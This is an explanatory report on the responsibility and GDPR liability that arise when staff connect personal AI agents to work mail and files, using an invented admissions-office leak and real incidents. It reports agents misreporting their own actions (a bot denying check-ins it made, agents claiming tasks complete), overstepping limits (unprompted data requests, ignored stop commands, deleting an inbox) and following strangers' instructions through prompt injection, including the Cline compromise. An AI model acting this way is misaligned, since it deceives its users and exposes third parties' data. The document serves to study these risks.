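# Responsibility for personal AI agents that staff connect to work mail and files themselves

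## What a personal agent is and how it reaches work mail and files

A personal AI agent is a program that one person sets up to do tasks on their behalf, such as reading and answering mail, moving appointments, filling in forms and following up with people who have not replied. In 2026 several of the largest technology companies began offering such programs to the general public. Many of their customers have jobs, and an agent can sort a work inbox as well as a private one. Staff may be able to connect an agent in a few minutes without anyone else's permission. The employer, university or public body behind the account may not find out unless the agent sends something to someone who should not have it. It is then far from clear whether responsibility for the harm lies with the person who connected the agent, the institution whose data it handled or the company that supplied it.

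An *agent* is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out with tools such as mail, files or a browser. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding such software on company laptops, describes a loop in which a program turns the model's output into actions, tools carry them out, and the results go back to the model, which picks the next action. A *personal agent* is an agent that an individual sets up and directs under their own account or installation. The *institution* is the employer, university or public body whose accounts and data the agent reaches. *Institutional data* is any data the institution holds or is responsible for, including the mail in a staff member's work account.

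*Formal deployment* means the institution's own decision to put a system into use, normally after a contract and a risk review. An *unregistered agent* is one that works with institutional data but is not listed in any of the institution's inventories or approvals.

The line between formal deployment and personal use is less clear than the definition suggests. OpenAI calls its agents "dots". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they became available by default in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces on 18 November 2026, unless an administrator opted out. Each member can create one "personal" dot there. A university that licensed ChatGPT for its staff may now have agents inside a product it approved, even though nobody there made a decision about agents. An agent that an employee runs on a private subscription is more clearly outside formal deployment, and more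 awkward for the institution.

### Pasting text and handing over a mailbox

When an employee pastes text into a chatbot, the employee picks the text, sees it and gets text back. Even this can leak company data. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot. But how much gets out is limited by how much employees are willing to copy and paste.

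A person gives an agent a goal, and the agent fetches the material it needs from whatever its permissions let it read. It can also act on what it finds by sending, sharing, editing or deleting, even while the person is asleep. Brand names do not help distinguish agents from chatbots. The name ChatGPT covers both a chatbot and OpenAI's dots, which are agents, so a rule that staff "may use ChatGPT" does not specify which is allowed.

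In an invented case used throughout this report, a university admissions officer pays for a personal agent with their own money. The officer connects it to their work mailbox and to a shared folder holding 400 applicant files. They ask it for updates on open applications, to be sent to a private chat channel on a messaging service the university does not run. One evening the agent reads the folder and posts a summary of the applicants to the channel. No attacker is involved. The university did not choose, buy or approve the agent and does not know that it exists. To do the same with a chatbot, the officer would have had to open 400 files and paste them in, and would probably have reconsidered after the first few.

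### The products

OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own machines. Claude Cowork is a mode of Anthropic's desktop app. The other well-known agents, Gemini Spark, Grok Bot, Muse and dots, run on their makers' computers and keep working after the user has left. Google introduced Gemini Spark in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), and SpaceXAI introduced Grok Bot in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). Meta (2026) offers Muse largely free of charge. OpenAI's dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Instinct is a messaging-based agent for personal use, according to Platformer's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

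The law differs by country, so it matters where these products are available. Meta launched Muse in the United States. In mid-July 2026, Google was still withholding Spark from the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to its change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to all three, including on the Plus plan that individuals buy (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). An admissions officer in Dublin or Leeds can therefore do what the officer in the invented example did.

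The makers build in checks. Meta promises that Muse asks the person before it sends an email, and Google describes Spark as designed to ask before "high-stakes actions" such as spending money or sending mail. With dots, users define what the agent may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). But all of these checks involve only the user, not the university, and a post to a channel that the officer set up for such updates may not trigger one. Users also check less over time. SpaceXAI publishes a testimonial from a salesperson who feels two to three times more efficient because the bot "does it without me verifying and reviewing".

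### How many people do this

The best-known surveys of unapproved AI at work cover chatbots and AI tools in general, and they predate most of the products above. Canale and Soulis collect the main ones. A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work. Of those who used AI, 78% brought their own tools, and 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. A 2025 global study of 48,000 people found that 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Of these, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer.

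Employees who bring their own tools are not necessarily breaking a rule, since many employers had none. In the 2025 study, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% avoided revealing that they had used it. IBM's breach study of the same year found that only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use, but its sample was not representative because every organisation in it had already suffered a breach.

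There is less data on agents, and it describes programmers. Agents can connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An "MCP server" is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as searching a mailbox. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server on their machines. Some of these servers were outside the central inventory. Canale and Soulis also cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something in the world, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

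None of these figures measures how many people have connected a personal agent to a work mailbox. Many staff will probably try a useful tool without asking, since they did so with chatbots. Applying the 50.8% to admissions offices would be a guess.

### App consent, step by step

ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a machine-written digest of an article in The Hacker News, lists several ways an agent can get access: consent screens, passwords saved in the agent's browser, keys and access tokens, and software on the user's own computer. The officer in the example would most likely use *app consent*, the approval that lets an outside application reach an account's data. It usually relies on a standard called OAuth, which most people have used without knowing its name.

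The officer presses "connect" in the agent's settings and picks the university's mail service. The browser opens a page run by the mail provider, such as Google or Microsoft, where the officer signs in as usual, with a code from their phone if the university requires one. The agent's maker never receives the password. The page then lists the permissions the maker has requested, typically to read mail, send mail as the officer, read every file the officer can open, and keep this access when the officer is not present. Some products let the user remove some of these permissions. Meta, for example, lets people choose whether Muse can only read their mail or can also send it.

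The officer then clicks to grant access, though in some institutions the officer can't do this until an administrator approves the agent. The click lets the agent into only the officer's own account, but that account can open the shared folder. Permission to read files therefore covers all 400 applications, along with anything else colleagues have shared with the officer over the years, including files the officer has long forgotten. Neither the colleagues nor the applicants see a consent screen. "Consent" here is a technical term for letting an app into an account, and it doesn't mean that any applicant agreed to anything.

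Once the officer has clicked, the provider normally issues two tokens, long strings of characters that the agent presents in place of a password. The access token opens the mailbox and files for a short time, often about an hour. The refresh token lets the agent get a new access token when the old one expires. With each request, the provider checks the access token and responds as if the officer had asked, within the permissions on the list. This is *delegated access*, in which the application acts with the permissions of the user who connected it. It can reach no more than the officer can, but that is still a lot.

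The refresh token lets the agent work even at three in the morning, when the officer is away. The agent's server uses it to renew access by itself, and the officer doesn't receive a new code by phone because they already passed that check when they approved the connection. This can continue for months. The approval also covers data that did not exist when the officer gave it. If the officer had connected the agent in September, when the folder was still empty, the approval would have covered every file that applicants sent by January.

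To end the access, the officer can disconnect the agent in its own settings or remove it from the list of connected apps in the mail account. An administrator can also withdraw the approval. The agent then cannot get new access tokens, though one already in use may work until it expires. Changing the password may not end the access, because only some services cancel existing tokens when the password changes.

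Revoking an agent's token stops it from reading anything more but doesn't delete the copies it has already stored. *Digital teammates deserve a seat at the company table*, a blog post by a software vendor, reports that Instinct could still summarise a user's mail from stored copies after the user had disconnected Google. The post is weak evidence for that particular incident, because the vendor was writing about another company's product.

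### Browsers, keys and local software

An agent can also use a website as a person would. Since 2 December 2026, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the sign-in once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that the model does not see the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password. Meta likewise says that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them.

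Hiding the password from the model keeps the password safe but does little to protect the mailbox, because a signed-in browser comes with no list of permissions from the mail provider. The agent can do anything the officer could do on the page, subject to the limits its maker builds in. Many institutions also use single sign-on, where one login opens the mail, the file store and perhaps the student records. SpaceXAI advertises that its bots can work on platforms "with no clean API or MCP", meaning services that offer other programs no proper way to connect. This means an agent can reach even an old records system that no outside application could ever connect to, if a member of staff can log in to it.

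Technically minded staff may prefer to connect an agent with a key. Many services let users generate one, under a name such as "API key" or "personal access token", so that their own scripts can use the account. The user copies the key into the agent's settings, usually without seeing a screen that names the agent. Anyone who has the key can use it, and in some services it works until the user deletes it. Since June 2026, according to Google's change log, Gemini Spark users have also been able to add their own apps by entering the web address of an MCP server. Staff who can run such a server can therefore link Spark to systems that aren't on any official list of connected apps.

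Software on the user's own computer may not need a new login. If the officer's laptop keeps a synchronised copy of the shared folder, the files are already on the disk, and a program that the officer starts can generally read what the officer can read. According to the MCP documentation, quoted by Canale and Soulis, a local server "runs with your user account permissions". OpenClaw works this way. So does the Mac version of Muse, which can reach files, calendar and messages (Miranda, 2026, *Meta lleva su IA a tu Mac*). In July, Google began letting users direct the Gemini app on their Mac from another device.

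In *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, the consultancy Forrester warns of a "silent super-user" with root-level permissions, meaning full control of the machine. Whether an agent has those permissions depends on how its owner installs it. The agent can reach the 400 files either way, because the officer's ordinary rights are enough.

Colleagues can also give an agent work data without connecting it to anything themselves. *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), from SpaceXSI (renamed since August), announces that users can share bots and bring them into Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls, where the bots learn from everyone they work with. A person who mentions an applicant in such a channel has passed institutional data to somebody else's agent.

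### Whose name is in the log

If the university learns of the leak and checks its records, it will probably find little besides the officer's name. NHI Mgmt Group's *Claude as a personal assistant exposes the agent identity gap*, an industry group's analysis, attributes this to identity and access management systems being designed on the assumption that a single human is doing the work. The group calls an agent that uses the human's access "a hidden extension of the employee", though how hidden it is depends on how it connects.

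| Way in | What the university's records may show | What cuts the access off |
|---|---|---|
| App consent | The officer's account, often with an identifier for the connected application beside it | Removing the application's approval |
| Signed-in browser | An ordinary session of the officer, perhaps from an unfamiliar network address | Ending the session; changing the password if the agent can still use it |
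| Key the user created | The officer's account, sometimes with the name of the key | Deleting the key |
| Software on the officer's computer | The officer's own laptop; for files already on the disk, possibly nothing | Removing the program or its rights on that machine |

App consent leaves the best trail, because the provider issues the token to a particular application and can record which one. Somebody still has to check that record and recognise the application's name. When an agent uses a signed-in browser, there may be no such record, and an investigator has to infer the agent's involvement from circumstantial evidence, such as 400 files being opened in four minutes, which is too fast for a person to be reading them.

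The university has no record of the post to the chat channel. If the agent runs in the cloud, the summary went from its maker's computer to a messaging service, and the university operates neither. A fuller history may well exist. Meta, for example, says that Muse shows people "a complete audit trail" of what it has done and plans to do. But Muse shows this trail to the user, so the university depends on the officer or the maker for the one record that separates the officer's actions from the agent's.

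### Can, may, and who answers

People who argue about personal agents often treat an answer to one of three separate questions as an answer to the other two, which causes much of the confusion in practice.

Technical settings at the university and its mail provider determine whether the officer can connect the agent. A working connection shows only that nothing blocked it. People naturally assume it means more, because the consent page looks official when it comes from the university's own mail provider and is reached through the university's own login.

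Whether the officer *may* connect it depends on the institution's rules, the officer's contract, the terms of the services involved and the law of the country. In *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of who should control agents inside user accounts, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out that a person who may do something in an account by hand does not automatically have the right to choose software to do it for them. They call that further authority a "delegation right" and say it should be revocable and stay within the permissions the user already has.

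Their model has a user, a maker of agents and a platform, and the dispute is between the user and the platform. A work account brings in the institution, which gave the officer access to applicants' files for the purposes of a job, so the officer has a weaker claim to hand that access on than a shopper has to hand on a shopping account. And Zhang and Xu, who are fairly sympathetic to delegation, would not protect an agent that exposes third parties' data outside the authorised task. The officer's agent did something very like that. (Theirs is a proposal about how the rules should work, and settles nothing about what the law in any country now permits.)

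Forrester advises institutions to state whether staff may run personal agents with work identities. Doing so could make the second question much easier to answer. If an institution has stated nothing, the officer and the university can each sincerely believe that the rules supported them.

Who *answers* for the result means who must deal with the applicants, pay, or face a regulator or a disciplinary hearing. This does not follow from the answers to the other two questions. A ban shows that the officer acted against instructions, but it does not settle whom the 400 applicants can turn to. Permission to use the agent does not show that anyone approved this particular message. Neither the officer's click on "accept" nor the fact that the maker's software wrote the summary settles whether the maker is liable. The answer can also differ between claims. For example, the university might owe the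 applicants an explanation while the officer owes one to the university.

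## What has gone wrong, with and without an attacker

Failures of personal agents look much alike from outside, because information or mail ends up somewhere the user did not want it. But the causes differ, and people tend to assign blame by cause. Sometimes the user gave the agent more access than the task needed, and sometimes the agent chose the wrong action or destination. A product may also do something its maker intended but its user did not expect, and an outsider can write text that misleads the agent.

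The 400 applicants in the admissions example suffer the same exposure whatever the cause. Most people would see the officer as a victim if a stranger's email had tricked the agent, but they will probably see the officer as careless for connecting the folder and setting up the private channel. Real cases usually have more than one cause, which makes it easy for everyone involved to blame someone else.

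### Shane Mac's bank details

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a technology company, connected Grok Bot to a bank account. Without any attacker involved, the bot then posted Mac's bank balances and spending in the company's Slack, its staff chat service. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reported on 7 October that the leak happened after agents shared one cloud computer.

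Grok Bot lets one person create several bots, each with its own name and job. They look like separate colleagues in the app, but they all work on the same computer. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, part of the product's documentation, explains that files and sign-ins on that computer "aren't isolated per Bot". (Customers manage Grok Bot through a Cursor-branded dashboard.) If a person signs in to a bank so that one bot can handle expenses, another bot that answers questions in the team's Slack can use the sign-in too.

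Bots can also pass information to each other directly. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* describes bots that work in parallel and exchange context, with one bot coordinating specialists for inboxes, expenses and recruiting. Either route could carry a personal bank balance into a work channel.

The product had also just made it easier to bring private finances and team chat together. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026), an update publicised on 30 September added bank connections, through a service called Plaid, and bots that a whole team can share. Mac may have connected the bank some other way.

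Cybernews ran Ancell's story under the remark that Mac "should've read the fine print". That seems a little harsh, because the warning about shared sign-ins appears in a passage on deleting a bot, and few people read about deletion before they connect anything. Mac granted the access, and the bot chose the wrong place to post. Still, listing bots under separate names suggests a separation that the underlying computer does not provide, and only the maker could change that.

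Mac's own data went from private life into work. The institution has more reason to worry about data going from work into private life, because then the person who made the connection is exposing somebody else's information. Suppose the admissions officer has one bot for work mail and another in a family group chat. If the bots share sign-ins, the family's bot can reach the applicants' folder, even though the officer never connected it to the folder and may sincerely believe it has no access.

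A leak in this direction is also harder to notice. The colleagues who saw Mac's balances could tell Mac, but relatives who saw applicants' details in a family chat would not know whom to tell and might not realize anything was wrong. An officer who changes jobs and deletes the work bot could also leave applicants' files behind. According to Cursor, deletion removes the bot's profile, conversation and routines, but files and sign-ins can stay on the shared computer until the user cleans them up.

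### Requests that nobody typed

In a test that the security company NewCore published in November 2026, two Grok Bots ran for five days and made 31 requests to connected work services without anyone prompting them, or about three a day for each bot. NewCore sells controls for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about them. But the bots' maker did not dispute the basic finding, and told NewCore that background check-ins are a feature.

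Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) explains that in a check-in, the bot starts a "turn" by itself. It processes the context it has, decides on an action, and reaches connected tools with the user's credentials. Ido Hoorvitch, the NewCore researcher, regards this as the product's core design rather than an ordinary bug that can be patched. The maker, SpaceXAI, had been open about the general idea in *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), which lists "work that starts without a prompt" among the things its designers wanted.

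The bot asks for permission before it writes data or changes anything in an app, so these requests were much less dramatic than a bot sending mail at night. Reading an institution's data still matters, because each request can bring more of it onto a computer the institution does not control.

Users had little chance to understand this. According to Ubergizmo, a short message during setup mentions that the bot keeps working while the user is away and interacts with connected apps, then scrolls off the screen without asking for agreement. The documentation and a change log mention automatic check-ins, but not that a check-in can open connected apps. The chat shows no record of the check-in, and when a user asks, the bot says it took no action.

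That false answer is arguably worse than the requests. If a university investigating a leak asks the officer whether the agent opened the applicants' folder on Tuesday night, the officer will probably look in the chat, find nothing, ask the agent, and pass on its denial in good faith. The university may then find the visit in its own log.

Press accounts are less clear about whether the bots disobeyed. Ubergizmo reports that the bot ignores commands to stop, and that users cannot halt the check-ins through chat. Raphael Kahan of the Israeli news site ynet, in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (2026), describes agents that tried to reach mail and calendars after users had refused. But a user who turns down a bot's offer to look at a calendar has not necessarily ordered it to stay out for good, so the bot could try again without overriding an order, though the user would have reason to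 be annoyed either way.

NewCore reported the behaviour to Grok Bot's support on 4 November. Eight days later, an update to the Cursor dashboard added a switch called "proactive messages" that lets a team's administrators turn off the check-ins. The switch is on by default, and its name suggests that it controls messages, though an administrator may care far more about the reading the bot does before sending them. A university cannot use the switch when an officer pays for a private subscription, because the university does not administer that subscription. SpaceXSI did not respond to Ubergizmo's request for comment.

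### Hospital records behind an open link

A default setting in an app builder also exposed a good deal of institutional data in November. Grok Build lets people make small apps and dashboards by describing them in words and then share them on the web. Kahan reports that the security company Claroc scanned the web addresses of these apps and found 37,571 active ones, of which anyone could open 35,578, almost 95%, without a password. By default, anyone with the link could open an app, and its address went automatically into public directories where a scanner could find it.

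Claroc estimated that about a tenth of the open apps held internal business or personal information, and that between 650 and 800 held information of high or critical sensitivity. Kahan's examples include a hospital network's list of more than 3,500 staff and an intensive care summary showing a patient's laboratory results and ventilation status. *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) adds corporate files and employee credentials. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reports that the supplier's own data also leaked, which makes it harder to blame all the leaks on naive customers.

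This is a confirmed exposure of institutional data, but not a breach traced to a personal agent, because the data got out through apps that people had published, and making such an app does not require connecting a mailbox. Researchers could open the pages, but that does not prove that anyone with bad intentions did. It does show that many people will accept a product's defaults when handling very sensitive material, including material their employer is responsible for.

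### Deleted mail and strangers' instructions

An agent can also do damage with mail its user wanted it to handle. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had started deleting Yue's inbox, even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. Yue said the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation to save space and lost the instruction to confirm.

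Yue was hardly an uninformed user. The mistake was relying on the agent to remember a rule. In its documentation, Cursor warns Grok Bot users of much the same problem and advises them to back safety boundaries with approvals and review rules "rather than memory alone". Withholding permission to delete mail, where the product allows it, prevents deletion far more reliably than an instruction in the chat.

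Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures deliberately in *Agents of Chaos*. They used OpenClaw to run six agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own email account, a virtual machine on which it could run commands, memory that lasted between conversations, and access to the chat service Discord. The organisers encouraged twenty AI researchers to try to break things while interacting with the agents over two weeks.

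The study distinguishes an agent's *owner*, who sets it up and can change or revoke its permissions, from *non-owners*, anyone else who interacts with it. Its eleven main cases include agents that followed instructions from non-owners, some of which led to access the owner had not intended. In another case, someone could pass as the owner. Shapira and colleagues sensibly conclude that a displayed identity does not prove authority.

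One agent faced a conflict over keeping something confidential and had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely, without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone. This removed the agent's ability to do its job and may have left the secret where it was. In several other cases, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. An officer who tells an agent to delete a misdirected file on applicants could therefore receive confirmation that it was deleted and still have a leak.

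These terms fit the admissions office awkwardly. The admissions officer is the owner. Every applicant who writes in is a non-owner, and the agent reads their messages all day. The university is also a non-owner, because it answers for the data but has no authority over the agent. If the university's data protection officer wrote to the agent telling it to stop, the agent would ideally treat that message as coming from a stranger.

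The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. The participants were trying to cause them, the agents had no restrictions on their tools, and some had administrator rights. Even so, one agent refused to help fake an email's sender, and another rejected an attempt at manipulation. The agents also mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to see whether anything needs attention, but this feature often failed during the study. Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out parts of a task on their own but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back.

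The study does not assign responsibility for the failures. It finds that they raise unresolved questions about accountability, delegated authority and who answers for downstream harm, and it calls on legal scholars and policymakers to address them. It uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, never of the agent. SpaceXAI uses the word more loosely when it describes wanting an agent that can "carry responsibility on its own". That may be a fair description of a workflow, but it does not identify anyone to whom an applicant could complain.

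### When an outsider's text misleads the agent

*Prompt injection* is text in a message, file or web page that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It can happen because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and does not always tell them apart. Someone may therefore be able to misuse the officer's agent without the officer's password, by getting the agent to read something they wrote, such as an email to the admissions mailbox, which is meant to receive mail from strangers.

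Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority, here the officer's, on behalf of someone who has none.

In January 2026, an attacker compromised Cline, an AI coding assistant, according to an account by the company Grith quoted in Krebs on Security (2026). The attacker put a misleading instruction into a public report about the software, where an automated workflow picked it up. After exploiting several further weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update of Cline. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and Grith describes the compromised Cline as passing that authority to an entirely separate agent, even though the developers had only used the official version.

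Grok Bot has had a similar weakness. According to Kahan, Omri Segev Moyal of the security company Profero found that one malicious command fed to the agent could be enough to take control of the server it runs on, and from there the user's connected email and calendar. Profero reported the flaw on 24 August. More than 75 days and 240 version updates later, it had still not been fixed. Kahan does not report any customer losing data through the flaw.

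The outsider is plainly to blame for an attack, but blaming the outsider may not help the applicants much if nobody can find them. Attention then turns to the people who made the attack possible. A supplier that has known about a flaw for 75 days can't easily call the attack unforeseeable. The officer has a better excuse because they had no way to inspect the product, but they still gave it access to a mailbox full of other people's data.

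### Who could have prevented it

In all of these cases somebody could have prevented the harm, or at least made it much less likely, by fairly ordinary means.

| Case | Who could have prevented it, and how |
|---|---|
| Mac's bank details in Slack | Mac, by keeping the bank away from bots that also worked in Slack; SpaceXSI, by separating each bot's sign-ins |
| Grok Bot's unprompted requests | SpaceXSI, by asking users first and showing each check-in in the chat; users, by disconnecting their work services; since 12 November, administrators of a team's bots |
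| Open Grok Build apps | SpaceXSI, by making apps private by default; the people who published them, by checking who could open them |
| Yue's deleted mail | Yue, by not letting the agent delete; OpenClaw's developers, by enforcing confirmation outside the agent's memory |
| Failures in *Agents of Chaos* | The owners, by giving the agents fewer powers; OpenClaw's developers, by having the software verify who is giving an instruction |
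| The attack on Cline | The attacker; the people who ran Cline's workflow, by not letting strangers' text trigger it unchecked |
| The flaw that Profero found | SpaceXSI, by fixing it after the report in August |

Employers hardly appear in the table. Mac's company could perhaps have kept such bots out of its Slack, but a university that doesn't know about an officer's private subscription cannot change the bot's settings or repair its flaws. It can act only where the agent connects to the university's own mail and files. In the admissions example that would have been enough, because requiring an administrator to approve new apps would have stopped the agent at the consent screen. More simply, the officer could have had the updates sent to the work mailbox instead of a private channel.

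## Who answers for personal data under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, makes the *controller* answer for the data from the start, so an applicant whose file has leaked does not first have to work out who could have prevented the leak. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost anything one can do with the data, including reading, storing and sending them. A *processor* is a separate person or company that processes data on the controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for an employer.

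Suppose the admissions officer works in Dublin. The university is clearly the controller of the 400 files, because it collected them to decide whom to admit. It is less obvious that the university is also the controller of what the agent did with them, because the officer alone decided to use the agent.

### Using the agent for work

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries, presumes in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) that an organisation controls the processing its employees do within its activities. In its example, a marketing department chooses the customers, data and channels for a campaign with considerable independence, but the company is still the controller because the campaign is part of its business and serves its purposes. The officer wanted updates on open applications,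 which are likewise a core part of a university's business.

The university could reasonably reply that it never determined how this processing happened. The Board reserves some decisions for the controller, such as who has access to the data and for how long, and the officer made those decisions alone by bringing in the agent's maker and a chat service.

That probably isn't enough to release the university from responsibility. The Board reads "controller" broadly, to avoid gaps in protection, and looks at what people do rather than at their formal titles. Under Article 29 of the GDPR, employees may process personal data only on the controller's instructions, and Article 32(4) requires the controller to take steps to ensure this. That duty would make little sense if an employee who departed from the instructions automatically released the employer from responsibility.

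### GP v juris GmbH

In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with an employer that blamed its staff. The German company juris runs a legal database. One of its customers, a self-employed lawyer called GP in the judgment, learned that juris was using GP's data for direct marketing, and in November 2018 objected in writing to all of it except newsletters. In January 2019, GP received two advertising leaflets addressed to GP by name. GP complained and asked for compensation in April, received another leaflet in May, and sent the next objection by bailiff.

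GP then sued in Saarbrücken for bailiff and notary costs and for the loss of control over the data. juris answered that it had a system for handling objections, and attributed the delay either to an employee who had not followed instructions or to the excessive burden of acting on GP's objections.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller is exempt from liability for damage only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused it. A German court asked whether an employee's failure is enough to prove this, and in April 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that it is not. Controllers have to ensure that their employees apply instructions correctly, and the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if controllers could avoid liability by blaming an employee.

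Under the judgment, the university, as controller, would have to prove that no breach of its own duties caused the applicants' damage. Those duties include the GDPR's basic principles, the general duty to take suitable measures, and the duty to keep data secure. Showing that it had a rule and the officer broke it would not be enough.

A ban on personal agents would therefore not be enough to protect the university. The applicants' lawyers would ask why the officer could get past the consent screen. If the university could have required an administrator to approve new apps but had not, it would have to explain why that was reasonable. It might succeed, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking cost into account. The Court also held in December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a leak does not in itself prove that the security was inadequate.

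Each applicant must also prove actual harm, because the Court of Justice has confirmed that an infringement of the GDPR is not in itself damage. Slight harm is enough, and even a brief loss of control over one's data can count. The payment is meant to compensate, not punish, so the gravity of the infringement does not increase it. Four hundred small payments could still be expensive, and national employment law determines whether the university can recover any of the money from the officer.

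An applicant to a university in Leeds cannot rely on the judgment in the same way. The UK kept these articles in its own version of the GDPR, but EU judgments made after 2020 do not bind UK courts, though the courts may take them into account.

### When the officer has purposes of their own

Any mistake a juris employee may have made was in the company's own marketing, and nobody suggested that the employee was pursuing private ends. By contrast, the European Data Protection Board treats an employee who takes the employer's data for their own purposes, such as setting up a company, as a controller, with all the liabilities that follow.

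National courts have reached similar results. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart treated a police officer as a controller in 2025 when it upheld a fine against the officer for looking someone up in a police database without any official reason. In England, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online out of a grudge against the company. The High Court ruled in 2017, under an older data protection law, that the auditor, not Morrisons, was the controller for that disclosure.

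The admissions officer is not much like either of them. The Board has in mind an employee who obtains data without authority and for purposes other than the employer's. The officer was allowed to open the folder and was keeping track of applications for the university. Working from the sofa with a tool they liked was also convenient for the officer, but almost every shortcut at work is convenient for the person who takes it. If convenience counted as a private purpose, employers would rarely be responsible for what their staff do with data.

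If the same agent remembers the files, the officer could ask it that evening which applicants live nearby and might like to babysit. The Board assesses each processing activity separately, so the university could be the controller for the morning's updates and the officer the controller for the list of babysitters, even if the university's log looks the same for both.

Even then, the Board adds in a footnote, the employer could retain some responsibility if the employee's private processing happened because of inadequate security. Whatever the officer's motives, the university would therefore still have to argue about whether its own safeguards were good enough, as it would under *juris*. The motives matter more to the officer, who as a controller could personally face a fine and claims from the applicants.

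### Why the household exemption does not help

The GDPR exempts individuals who process data in a "purely personal or household activity", which its preamble defines as one with no connection to professional or commercial activity. Handling university applications is professional activity, so the exemption doesn't cover the officer, even if they pay for the agent themselves and run it from a private account.

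The exemption probably wouldn't cover the list of babysitters either, because the officer has the data only through the job. The police officer in Stuttgart also acted without an official reason, and the court applied the GDPR anyway. The Court of Justice has long read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden could not use it for a public web page describing colleagues, and in *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner could not use it for a security camera that also filmed the street.

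If the agent reads only the officer's private mailbox, the officer is probably exempt from the GDPR, but the supplier is not, because the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. Friends who write to that mailbox therefore keep some protection, but they have to seek it from the supplier.

### A supplier without a contract

The GDPR requires a university to have a written contract with any processor it chooses. Among other things, the processor must follow the university's documented instructions, help answer people's requests about their data, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The university in the example has no such contract. The supplier's only customer is the officer, who accepted its standard terms, probably without reading them.

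In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) regards an outside company as a processor if it provides the agent as a service and handles personal data as part of the controller's processing. According to the European Data Protection Board, a company can be a processor even if nobody has signed a contract, but the missing contract is then an infringement for which authorities can fine both the controller and the processor. On this view, the university has unknowingly been breaking the law since the officer clicked "connect". This seems harsh, though a regulator can consider the circumstances when deciding on a fine.

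A weakness of this view is that the Board expects a controller to give final approval to how a processor works, and the university approved nothing. One could instead treat the supplier as a controller in its own right, which received the data from someone who had no authority to pass them on. But the supplier would then need its own legal basis for handling the applicants' data, and it is hard to see what that would be.

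The supplier is probably best seen as a processor without a contract while it carries out the officer's task, and as a controller for anything it does with the data for its own ends, such as training AI models. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December. According to the statement, several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but have now committed not to. The Commission considers such training incompatible with the GDPR, and points out that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know it is there. The statement does not cover employers or staff.

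Unlike the agent's maker, the chat service merely transmits messages. In the Board's view, the controller of a message's contents is normally whoever the message comes from, not the company that transmits it. Here, that means the university if the officer was acting for it.

The missing contract causes practical problems whichever label is right. If the agent's maker has a breach, it may not tell the university, because it knows only the officer. The university also has to tell applicants who receives their data, and it can't name the company if it doesn't know the company is receiving it.

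### Reporting a breach that nobody has noticed

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security, accidental or not, that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The summary in the private channel would almost certainly qualify. Arguably, the breach happened earlier, when the agent's maker first got access to the folder.

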